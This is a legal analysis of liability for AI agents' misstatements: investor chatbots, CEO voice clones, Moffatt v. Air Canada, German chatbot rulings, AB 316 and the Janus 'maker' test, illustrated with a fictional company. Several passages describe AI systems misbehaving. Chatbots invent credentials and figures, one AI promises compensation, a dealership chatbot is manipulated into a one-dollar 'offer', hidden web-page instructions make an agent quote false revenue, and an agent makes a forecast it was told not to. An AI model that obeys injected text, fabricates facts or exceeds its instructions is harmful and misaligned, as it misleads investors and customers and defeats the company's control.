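# Who Is Responsible When an AI Agent Makes a Material Misstatement for an Organization

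## What does it mean for an AI agent to speak for an organization?

A company speaks through people, such as the finance chief who signs the quarterly report, the press officer who sends out a release, or the customer service employee who answers the phone. Courts and regulators treat many of these people's statements as the company's own, which lawyers call attribution. A misstatement is a false statement of fact, or one that misleads by leaving something out. The company may have to pay for a misstatement, and in some cases the people who wrote or approved it may have to pay too.

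AI systems now do part of this work. *Investor Relations and Generative AI* (2023), an early guide from the US law firm Orrick, listed tasks that AI could take over from staff who deal with shareholders, such as drafting quarterly earnings reports and identifying the most common questions from past earnings calls, where a company presents its results to analysts and investors. None of these tasks involved addressing investors directly. Three years later, AI systems also voice chief executives' remarks on those calls and answer investors' questions on company websites.

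People often call such systems "agents", a loose term. *Agent Washing* (2026), a guide from another law firm, Debevoise, says it can refer to anything from a chatbot that makes a single request to another program to a system that plans, retrieves data and acts across a company's software. For questions of responsibility, it is more useful to define an AI agent narrowly, as an AI system that can take actions, such as answering, posting or sending messages, without a person approving each one. How sophisticated the system is does not matter here, only that no one checks the message before it goes out.

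### Four arrangements

Making a statement involves deciding what to say and whether to release it. Current uses of AI fall into four arrangements, depending on who makes these two decisions.

| Arrangement | Who settles the words | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A person, starting from an AI draft | A person |
| Scripted delivery | A person, before the event | A person; the AI supplies a voice or a face |
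| Live answering | The AI agent, during the exchange | No one for each answer; a person switched the agent on |
| Unreviewed publishing | The AI agent | No one for each item; the agent posts to the public |

By the narrow definition, only live answering and unreviewed publishing involve an AI agent at all.

Professional advice assumes that AI will be used for drafting. The stock exchange operator Euronext presents AI as a way to shorten research and writing, while the investor relations officer still exercises judgment. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), a website on US securities law, recommends using AI to help draft filings but not to make decisions, and says a lawyer should check every financial table, exhibit reference and legal citation. This kind of review by an authorized person before release is called pre-approval, and it is part of a company's disclosure controls, the procedures by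 which it gathers, checks and approves what it must tell the public.

An AI agent that drafts text raises few new questions about responsibility, because the person who issues the text adopts all of it, even if they only skimmed it. The risk is that a fluent draft won't be reviewed carefully. Orrick advised that people who know the company should analyze AI output, "not just proofread" it, and warned that regulators might call a thin review negligent or even reckless.

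The best-known case of scripted delivery took place on April 24, 2026, during the first-quarter results call of Customers Bancorp, a Pennsylvania bank holding company. About half an hour in, the chief executive, Sam Sidhu, said his prepared remarks had been "delivered by my AI clone, not read by me" (Burleigh, 2026, in *Fortune*, quoting CNBC). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026), the finance chief, Mark McCollom, made a point of saying that his own presentation "was me the whole time", and one analyst said she was still recovering from the shock. Sidhu then took questions himself on deposits, a bad apartment-development loan and an apparent slowdown in the growth of the bank's payments service.

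The clone apparently read from a finished text, since Sidhu called the remarks "prepared" and contrasted the clone's delivery with reading them out himself. AI may well have helped write that text, but the words would have been fixed before the clone spoke them. The remarks included specific numbers, and MarketBeat's summary of the call, *Customers Bancorp Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, attributes to Sidhu the figures of 16% annualized growth in deposits and 15% in loans. If either figure had been wrong, the error would have been in a script that somebody at the bank had approved, and it is hard to see why the voice should change who answers for it. The one new risk is that the voice software garbles a figure.

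Sidhu called the performance "a first in the history of public-company earnings calls", but other companies had already done something similar. In November 2024 the language-learning company Duolingo had Lily, a chatbot character from its app, briefly stand in for its chief executive and summarize the quarter in a video. *Duolingo's new eyerolling emo chatbot Lily briefly replaces CEO on investor call* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that the video supposedly took seven minutes to make. An AI clone of Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, delivered results in December 2024 and again in May 2025. Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, also used an avatar on an earnings call in May 2025. He made it with a Zoom product that, according to TechSpot, has an avatar speak a script the user types. Yuan's script openly mentioned the avatar. The Customers call may have differed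 only in how long the audience had to wait to learn that an AI was speaking.

In June 2025 Klarna went further and opened a telephone line on which a clone of Siemiatkowski's voice talks with callers, with no script for a person to approve. Shibu (2025) describes calling it in *I Called Klarna's New AI Hotline to Talk to the Company's 'CEO'*. Klarna had evidently set limits, because when Shibu asked about Affirm, a competitor, the clone replied, "I don't discuss other companies and their offerings." It answered other questions with improvised generalities about empowering people and being transparent. Klarna's staff receive a transcript and a summary of each call, but only after the caller has heard the answers.

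Several companies have put something similar in front of investors. ZIGUP, a vehicle and mobility company listed in London, offers "an AI search tool to support your questions" on its investor pages. The consultancy Black Sun Global cites it as an early adopter, alongside Informa, whose website takes questions about twenty years of the company's performance. Other firms sell these tools ready-made, including the investor-communications firm Notified. Hargrave's *Introducing IR Website Chatbot* describes Notified's chatbot as drawing on sources that the company has approved, such as its investor website, regulatory filings and stock data. The company can set how the chatbot responds to certain topics, and staff can later read every question and answer. TSX's *Answir*, on the Toronto exchange's website, promises "instant, compliant responses" from a competing product. Both are sales pages,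 and nobody can guarantee that answers will be compliant before they are written. Approving the sources does not amount to approving the answers, because a chatbot that writes its own replies composes new sentences each time and can combine two correct figures into a wrong one.

A company can also go from having an AI agent draft text to having it answer people directly, without much noticing the change. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on his interviews, writings and internal messages to help him compose drafts. The drafts impressed him so much that he let the bot talk to his more than 1,000 employees, which meant he no longer read its words before they did. The stakes were lower than they would be with investors because the audience was internal,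 but letting the bot talk to investors would be the same step.

A company's own agent answering investors live is different from a general-purpose chatbot answering an investor's questions about the company. If the company neither runs the chatbot nor chose to have it speak, the company is not, on the face of it, the speaker when the chatbot gets a figure wrong. Notified (2026) urges companies to test regularly what outside AI systems tell people about them, since these systems now answer many investors' questions, and that may still be prudent.

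Clear examples of a company publishing unreviewed AI text about itself are hard to find. The closest is MarketBeat's summary of the Customers call, which carries a note that "narrative science technology" generated it from financial data for the sake of speed. The summary attributes the clone's words to Sidhu and mentions the clone in only one sentence, well down the page. It is unclear from the note whether a person checked the text before publication. MarketBeat was also writing about another company's results. An issuer, meaning a company whose shares or bonds the public holds and which therefore owes disclosure duties, would take on much more risk by letting an agent post about its own results.

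### False statements by AI and false claims about AI

Most legal activity on AI and disclosure concerns "AI washing" rather than statements made by AI agents. Debevoise defines AI washing as a company overstating either its use of AI or what its AI can do. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged two investment advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, over such claims. Fortune (2024) reported that Delphia had falsely claimed to use AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". People wrote that claim, and AI had no part in making it.

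The same goes for a more recent case. In August 2026 the SEC filed settled charges against an AI start-up and its founder for allegedly misrepresenting projected revenue, valuation and customer demand (*GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026). A start-up in any other industry could have faced those charges.

Private lawsuits follow the same pattern. In *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, Shah, Riper and Nasta counted 51 US class actions with AI-related allegations from 2020 through 2025. Sixteen were filed in 2025, about 8% of all securities class actions that year. Of the 51 suits, 33 alleged AI washing, 18 alleged a failure to disclose AI-related risks or limitations, and 6 alleged the breakdown of an algorithm, with some suits in more than one category. The algorithm suits are closest to this report's subject because they concern errors by an AI system.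 In the case against the lender Upstart, investors alleged that its credit model mispriced loans when interest rates rose. Even there, the complaint was that managers had failed to tell investors about the model's shortcomings, a task that was entirely human. None of the three categories covers a misstatement that an AI system composed.

A company can also make a misstatement when it describes how people supervise its agent. If it assures investors that a person approves every answer the agent gives, and nobody does, that assurance is a misstatement regardless of what the agent has told anyone. Debevoise warns against the opposite error, which it counts as "agent washing": marketing an agent as autonomous when it needs approval before it communicates with outsiders. Regulators, customers and journalists can check such claims fairly easily by comparing them with what the system does.

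As of early December 2026, no published securities enforcement case appears to concern a false statement that an AI system generated for a company, and the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, has not signaled that one is coming. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports two concerns that Woodcock described to Reuters on October 30. He questioned whether AI companies are "making accurate disclosures about material information" at a time when investors fear a bubble, and he said AI has made scams cheaper to produce at scale. His published remarks do not address companies whose own AI agents talk to investors. Former SEC chair Gary Gensler gave a more relevant opinion, though it did not settle a case. According to Intelligize's *Top Four Artificial Intelligence Risks on SEC's Radar*, he stressed that companies are responsible for releasing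 correct information to the public, which the article applies to information that AI generates.

The lack of cases is weak evidence of where the law stands, because investor-relations agents that answer live are recent and nobody else may ever notice a wrong answer given to one person in a chat window. The two US prohibitions that Orrick describes, on untrue statements of material fact and on giving material information to some outsiders before the public, have no exception for machine-written text.

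### An invented example

Because there is no real case to work from, this section uses a fictional company, Larkfield Tools, whose shares are listed in New York. Its first quarter ended on March 31, and it will publish the results on April 28. Revenue was $200 million. The finance department knows this, but the market doesn't, and analysts expect $225 million. On April 14, an investor opens the chat window on Larkfield's investor page and asks the company's AI agent how the quarter went. Small print below the window warns that answers may contain errors. No employee sees the agent's reply before the investor does.

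In Version A, the agent replies that revenue was $230 million. This false figure makes an 11% shortfall against expectations look like a small success. It is very likely material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably weigh it in deciding whether to buy or sell. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, forbids material misstatements. But fraud under that rule requires scienter (intent to deceive or, in most US courts, recklessness), and nobody at Larkfield knew that the agent would give this figure. The rule's ban on untrue statements also applies only to the statement's "maker", the person or entity with ultimate authority over its content and release.

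In Version B, the agent replies that revenue was $200 million. This is true, but the investor now knows it two weeks before everyone else and can sell. The figure is material nonpublic information, meaning material facts about an issuer that the public does not yet have. Giving it to one investor first is selective disclosure. Regulation FD, a US rule from 2000, requires issuers to publish what they selectively disclose.

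**Version C.** The agent forecasts that revenue will grow by 12% next year and does not mention the past quarter. No one at Larkfield has approved such a forecast, and growth turns out to be far lower. The forecast could not yet be checked against any fact on April 14, so the argument will be about whether it had a reasonable basis.

Version B can happen only if the agent has access to the unreleased figure, perhaps through a draft press release in a shared folder. Versions A and C can happen without that access, because a language model can produce a plausible number without a source. Cutting the agent off from internal files would therefore do a lot to prevent version B but little to prevent the other two.

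Regulators, investors and customers can all act on a misstatement, though on different grounds. The SEC can investigate any of the three versions. As Orrick points out, some charges require only negligence, not intent to deceive, so "I did not know" may be no defense. Investors who bought shares because of the $230 million figure can sue for their losses. These suits are usually class actions, which are unlikely if the agent made the statement to one person in a private chat, unless that person posts a screenshot. Larkfield's customers have no reason to care about its revenue, but if the same agent misinforms a customer about a warranty or a refund, the customer may have a claim under contract or consumer law.

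If Larkfield had used AI only for drafting, an employee would have seen the $230 million figure before sending it and had a fair chance of catching the problem. If a clone of the chief executive had read out the results on April 28, a wrong figure would have gone out only if whoever approved the script had missed it. If the AI had published the figure without review, the false figure in version A would have reached the whole market instead of one investor, and far more people would have traded on it. The true figure in version B would have come out two weeks early, but nobody would have had a head start if everyone saw it at the same moment.

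## Can an organization disown what its AI agent said?

Usually it can't. Suppose the investor who read the $230 million figure sues Larkfield, and Larkfield answers that its software wrote the figure without any employee's involvement. Courts in Canada and Germany have rejected versions of this defense, California bars one form of it by statute, and US contract law has mostly ruled it out since about 2000. Larkfield could still win the case after losing this argument, because the investor must also prove the rest of the claim, such as carelessness or fraud. A company probably can disown the words in a few situations, most clearly when someone has hijacked its account.

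### How a person's words become the organization's

Judges developed the rules of attribution for human representatives. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't a statute, but courts often cite it. The Restatement defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An "AI agent" isn't an agent in this sense, and the shared word causes a lot of confusion.

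An agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked for, plus whatever the agent reasonably believes the request includes. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) give the example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx when the post office would have charged $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx because the document was urgent and the boss gave no other instructions. Actual authority covers speech in the same way, so an investor relations officer whose job is to explain Larkfield's published results has actual authority to do so in whatever words seem sensible.

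Apparent authority depends on what the listener could reasonably believe about the speaker's authority. That belief must trace back to something the principal did, such as giving the speaker a title and a company telephone number. Suppose Larkfield has privately forbidden the officer to discuss unreleased results, and the officer tells a caller that revenue was $230 million. The officer had no actual authority to say so, but the ban probably won't help Larkfield, because the caller didn't know about it and Larkfield had given the officer the job of answering such questions. A professional investor, who knows that companies don't announce results by telephone, might have a harder time showing that the belief was reasonable.

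Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for an agent's false statement if the agent had apparent authority to make it and the statement is a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud or negligent misrepresentation). The principal is liable even if the agent was acting for private ends. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court applied this principle to an engineering society that writes safety codes. Two volunteers on its committees, one of whom worked for a maker of boiler safety devices, helped produce a letter on the society's stationery implying that a competitor's device was unsafe. The Court held the society liable under antitrust law even though it had not approved the scheme, and regardless of whether it benefited.

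These rules exist to protect the people who deal with agents. Desai and Riedl point out that if principals could keep the good bargains their agents made and disavow the bad ones, nobody could safely rely on an agent.

### Why software is a tool and not a legal agent

Legal agency requires consent from both sides, and software cannot consent. The law also relies on the threat of lawsuits and lost pay to keep agents in line, and these threats do not deter a program. A comment in the Restatement therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. On this view, what Larkfield's AI agent writes in a chat is Larkfield's own statement, much as a misprint in its brochure would be.

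A company can be worse off when its AI agent makes a misstatement than when an employee does. It can sometimes argue that an employee strayed so far from the job that nobody could reasonably have thought the employee was speaking for the company. But if the company itself switched on the AI agent, there is no second person whose authority it could dispute.

Legal scholars disagree about how useful agency law is for AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) analyzes them using agency law and economists' theory of what goes wrong when people delegate. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. This raises questions that lawyers have long asked about human agents, such as whether the agent may use any platform it likes, when it must report back, and whether it may pass work on to other agents. Kolt doubts that the usual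 remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret, and calls for new legal and technical infrastructure.

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, agree that agency law doesn't transfer directly to software. They criticize Kolt partly for concentrating on harm to the principal and neglecting third parties. That criticism is strong here because the person harmed by a misstatement is nearly always a third party. They also trust ordinary engineering more than Kolt does, especially the interfaces through which programs send each other requests, since a seller's system can reject an order. This seems less promising for false statements. A company can use such an interface to stop its agent from posting on social media, but not to stop it from writing a wrong number in a chat it is supposed to be having.

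Their broader warning is that treating software as if it were a human agent may lead people to give it legal personhood, and with it give companies a liability shield. They direct this less at Kolt than at writers who would go further, such as Chopra and White, who concluded in 2011 that the law would eventually need to recognize increasingly independent software as a legal person. The danger is real, but only if the software becomes a separate legal person that can be held solely liable. Merely calling an AI agent an "agent" would leave the company liable, because most of the rules above exist to attach liability to the principal. Software with its own legal personhood would probably have no money, so an injured listener who won a claim against it would be unlikely to collect anything.

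### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known attempt to disown a chatbot's words failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for a partial refund on November 17, but the airline refused. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

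Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's paraphrase, though it has become famous as Air Canada's defense. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill discussed below, reproduces a press report that attributes it to the airline. Air Canada's actual argument was in a way bolder, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their human representatives tell customers too, and the airline gave no reason why it should be an exception.

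Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The statement was therefore Air Canada's, but Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada said that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, and he accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. The airline also invoked its contract terms but never produced them, so that defense failed too.

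The award came to $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. (The tribunal added up the two tickets as $1,630.36, when they come to $1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to a slip in arithmetic.)

This small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and neither side argued the case in depth. Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place about three weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may well have picked from prewritten replies. The tribunal based its finding of carelessness on little more than the wrong answer itself, since the airline apparently presented no evidence of testing. Good test records might help another company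 defend itself against a finding of carelessness, but they would not help it argue that the chatbot's statement was not its own.

### Later rulings in Germany, China and the United States

A German court reached the same result after much fuller argument. The cosmetic-treatment company Aesthetify, whose two managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were, and in further answers gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training. A consumer association sued, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims.

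Aesthetify argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot, that the chatbot had drawn only on the company's own texts, which contained nothing false about the doctors' qualifications, and that its answers came from calculations no person controlled. The court held that the chatbot was a technical means by which Aesthetify communicated with customers, and that the company had enough control over it. Aesthetify had shown this control after the complaint, when it easily fixed the problem by instructing the chatbot to answer neutrally and adding a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes, observing that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's.

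Accurate source texts may not protect companies that buy investor chatbots like those Notified sells, which draw only on approved documents. Aesthetify's documents were apparently correct, but the company was still held responsible for the false sentence.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Hamm and *Moffatt* rulings may point to a trend of courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable", meaning liable without fault, for what chatbots say on the companies' own websites. This slightly overstates the rulings. *Moffatt* did require carelessness, though the tribunal found it readily. The Hamm case concerned an order to stop, which does not require fault under German unfair competition law, and Aesthetify had to pay the association only €260 for a warning letter, plus interest and legal costs. The Hamm ruling may also change. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale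 Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), it was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Two other German rulings concern AI systems that made statements about outsiders. On August 6, 2025, the AI-written account @grok on X told a user that the campaign group Campact got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any. In September, the Hamburg regional court issued an interim injunction against the account's operator (LG Hamburg, 2025). heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies the operator as xAI, Grok's developer. The court held that the operator had made the statements its own by presenting them on its account. It also thought readers would give the posts extra weight because the AI described its statements as based on facts. This is the closest thing so far to a ruling on publishing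 AI output without review.

The second case, LG München I (2026), concerned the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Two Munich publishing companies complained that a summary had linked them to scams and subscription traps after mixing in information about unrelated firms. Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information and was liable only once somebody had notified it of an obvious violation. The court disagreed and granted most of the injunction the publishers sought. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, which put them outside the protection that European law gives to search engines and hosts.

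A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion. Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, reported that a man surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university in June 2025. The system invented a campus, repeated the claim when he objected, and finally promised him compensation if it was wrong, suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there and lost. The court reasoned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot make binding declarations of its own, and that the developer had never authorized it to make any on the company's behalf. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, neither side appealed the January 2026 judgment, and Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault.

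The Hangzhou and Hamm courts both started from the idea that software is not a person but reached opposite results, partly because Liang relied on a promise. A promise binds a company only if the company in some sense meant to make it, whereas a company can mislead people without meaning to. Liang also asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, while Aesthetify put a chatbot on its own website to talk about its own doctors. An issuer's investor chatbot is much closer to Aesthetify's.

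As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no comparable US decision. The following month, Google failed to get conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by its AI dismissed, a ruling that only lets the case continue, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California bars one version of the argument. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2026.

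The law was largely a precaution, since the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cited *Moffatt* as an attempt at this defense but identified no defendant who had succeeded with it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill because they feared that judges would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), records that the Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025 to clarify this point. The final text lets defendants raise any other affirmative defense, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or entity was also at fault.

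Larkfield therefore could not argue in a California court that it is blameless because its agent made up the $230 million by itself. It could still argue that the investor bought the shares for other reasons, that it could not have foreseen the error, or that the AI supplier had shipped a faulty update. The foreseeability argument is close to the banned one, and judges will have to work out how to distinguish them. It may not help much in practice, since any company that installs a chatbot in 2026 has had years of warning that chatbots invent things.

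AB 316 does not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their claims, as its supporters acknowledged. Because a state cannot change the defenses to a federal claim, the law will matter mainly in state-law suits, such as those for negligent misrepresentation, and not in suits under Rule 10b-5. In Rule 10b-5 suits, the court must also decide who the statement's maker was.

### Electronic agents in contract law

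US law dealt with automated promises long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages "without review or action by an individual". This closely matches the definition of an AI agent used here. Under the act, interactions between a person and an electronic agent, or between two electronic agents, can form a contract even if no human knew of the terms. The drafters' commentary describes the electronic agent, despite its name, as a tool of whoever uses it.

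The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more cautious. Under it, nobody can challenge a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". That condition does not establish when an action is attributable.

If Larkfield's customer service agent offers a refund and the customer accepts, Larkfield may therefore have a contract that none of its employees has seen. The uniform act's rule on mistakes favors the person dealing with the agent. A customer who mistypes an order can undo it if the system gave no chance to correct the error and the customer acts promptly. A company whose own agent quotes the wrong price must rely on the general law of mistake, which helps mostly when the customer knew or should have known that the price was wrong.

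Neither act covers false statements as such. An investor does not make a contract with Larkfield by reading a wrong revenue figure. The acts are useful mainly as a precedent, because legislators chose to hold users of unsupervised software to its results.

### Manipulation, hijacking and exceeded instructions

In December 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. The visitor then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, and the chatbot agreed. The dealership did not hand over the car, and it is hard to imagine a court making it do so. The visitor had largely dictated the chatbot's answer and could not reasonably have believed that the dealership meant it.

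German courts have hinted at a similar limit. The Hamm court expressly left open whether a company is responsible for false replies that a user provokes with slanted questions, because the questions to Aesthetify's chatbot had been neutral. In a 2025 copyright case, a Munich court accepted that responsibility for an output can shift to a user who provokes it, but not when the user's prompts are simple.

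An organization probably has a weaker case for disowning a statement when the person who manipulated the agent is not the person it misled. Someone might hide an instruction in a web page or document that Larkfield's agent reads, so that the agent quotes a false revenue figure to the next investor who asks. That investor has done nothing wrong and sees an ordinary answer on the company's own website. Larkfield could blame the attacker, and AB 316 would let it present evidence of the attacker's fault. But Larkfield would probably still be responsible for the statement, because it chose to connect its agent to material that outsiders can write, and this kind of attack is well known. The dealership's visitor could also have misled other people by posting the chatbot's reply without the instructions that led to it.

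A company has its best chance of disowning a statement when an intruder posted it from a hijacked account. In January 2024 an intruder took over the SEC's account on X and falsely announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. The price of bitcoin jumped, then fell once the SEC denied the news. The post looked official, and many people reasonably believed it. But apparent authority also requires that the belief come from something the principal did, and in a hijacking the intruder creates the deception. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act supports the same conclusion. It attributes an electronic record to a person only if it was that person's act, which a party can prove by showing, among other things, how well a security procedure worked.

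A company in that position could still face a claim that it guarded the account carelessly. It could also lose its defense if it leaves the false post up after discovering it, because a court might decide that it had adopted the statement. Hijacking can also be hard to distinguish from manipulation. An intruder who logs in as Larkfield and types a message has replaced the company as the speaker. But if the intruder secretly rewrites the standing instructions of Larkfield's AI agent, the company's own system is still running and answering on its website, and a court could treat that as either hijacking or manipulation.

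The most common problem will be an agent that does something its instructions forbid. In version C of the Larkfield example, the agent forecasts 12% growth. Suppose Larkfield had instructed it never to make forecasts. If a human officer had broken that rule, Larkfield would still be liable under apparent authority, so long as the investor could reasonably believe that the officer was allowed to give forecasts. If the AI agent is a tool, the forecast is Larkfield's own statement despite the private instruction. A warning below the chat window might affect whether the investor was right to rely on the answer, but it would not change whose statement it was.

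The instruction can still help Larkfield show that it took care, or at least that it did not intend to mislead anyone. How much it helps will depend on whether anyone tested it, because language models often depart from their instructions. Some businesses don't dispute responsibility for what their AI said. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder whose AI customer service software quoted wrong prices. He honored them and kept testing the software to prevent further mistakes. A company can afford to do that when the error is a discount on one order, but it cannot honor a false revenue figure, and the investor may already have traded by the time it issues a correction.

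## Did the company, an officer or the AI supplier legally make the statement?

The company almost certainly made the statement if it presented the AI agent to investors under its own name. A chief executive may also be a maker, mainly of statements issued in the executive's name, but the AI supplier usually won't be. Agency law may be enough to attribute the $230 million figure to Larkfield for a negligence claim. However, Rule 10b-5(b), which bans false statements, applies only to the maker of a statement, and the Supreme Court has defined "maker" more narrowly. No US court appears to have applied that definition to words an AI agent composed.

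### *Janus* and the test of ultimate authority

The leading case is *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court decided who made the statements in mutual fund prospectuses. Janus Capital Group, a listed company, had created the funds, and its subsidiary Janus Capital Management ran them. The funds legally belonged to a separate trust, Janus Investment Fund, which the funds' investors owned. The trust had its own board, and only one trustee had ties to the management company. But all the trust's officers were also officers of that company, and the plaintiffs alleged that its employees had drafted the prospectuses.

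Readers could take the prospectuses to mean that the managers would curb market timing, a legal strategy that exploits delays in how funds price their shares and costs other investors money. In September 2003, New York's attorney general alleged that Janus had secretly allowed market timing in several funds. Investors withdrew large sums, and the parent company's share price fell nearly 25% in under four weeks. Its shareholders sued both the parent and the management company.

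They lost by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a statement's maker is whoever has "ultimate authority" over it, including its content and whether to release it. Anyone without that control can only suggest what to say. Thomas compared the management company to a speechwriter, who may write every word of a speech, though the speaker takes the credit or blame. The trust had the legal duty to file the prospectuses and had filed them, so it alone made the statements in them.

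The government wanted "make" to mean "create", which would have let investors sue anyone who supplied false information for another person's statement. The Court refused, partly because Congress never expressly gave investors a right to sue under Rule 10b-5. Judges had inferred that right, and the majority thought it should stay narrow.

Two of the Court's remarks bear on AI agents. It said that attributing a statement to someone is ordinarily "strong evidence" that this party alone made it. The management company had put the prospectuses on its website, but the Court held that merely hosting a document does not show that the host adopts it or controls what it says.

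In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer objected that several people can make a statement together, and that officials constantly make statements their superiors could have changed. He was most concerned about managers who write a false prospectus that fools both their own board and the public. Those managers would not count as makers of the statement, which would leave only an innocent maker. The title of Langevoort's *Lies Without Liars?* (2013) refers to this gap. Langevoort suspects that the majority was influenced by the unusual facts of the case, in which shareholders of one company were suing over documents written for investors in another entity.

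### AI drafts and cloned voices

When a company uses AI only for drafting, *Janus* is easy to apply. The AI is in the speechwriter's position, so if Larkfield files a quarterly report that began as an AI draft, Larkfield is the maker of the statements in it.

It is less clear whether Larkfield's chief executive and finance chief are also makers. Both must personally certify the company's quarterly and annual reports. Defendants have argued since *Janus* that only the company has ultimate authority over a filing, but Langevoort found that early decisions mostly left top executives open to liability, as long as the filing sufficiently attributed the statements to them. Filings usually don't explicitly attribute statements to people further down the hierarchy. One Arizona court did treat a chief technology officer as a maker because he had helped prepare and review a disclosure, which Langevoort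 thinks stretches the concept quite far. An engineer who only chose the drafting software would be much less likely to be treated as a maker.

Thomas's speechwriter comparison in *Janus* assumed that whoever delivers a speech controls its content, but the Customers Bancorp voice clone had no control over what it said. Ultimate authority therefore stays with the bank and with whoever could change the script. Because the clone spoke as Sam Sidhu, attribution also points to him personally. A chief executive who let a clone read a script he had never looked at would probably be a maker as well. He could have read and changed it, and the *Janus* test depends on whether he had that authority, even if he didn't use it.

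### Words that no person saw

That distinction is decisive when an agent answers questions live or publishes without review. When Larkfield's agent tells an investor that revenue was $230 million, nobody at Larkfield has chosen the figure or approved its release.

Larkfield could argue that it therefore had no ultimate authority over this statement. In *Janus*, the Court wrote about control over a statement, and Larkfield controlled only a machine that produces statements. Its instructions influenced the language model's answer without determining it, much as a speechwriter influences a speech. A judge who reads *Janus* very literally might find this argument appealing.

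The better argument is that Larkfield was the maker. Larkfield decided to put the agent on its investor page and chose which documents the agent could use. It could have required an employee to approve each answer, or switched the agent off. Larkfield therefore had authority over both the content and the release of the answers, even though it chose not to exercise it. In *Janus*, the trust was the maker even though the management company's people allegedly did the drafting and the trust's board may have known nothing about the secret trading arrangements.

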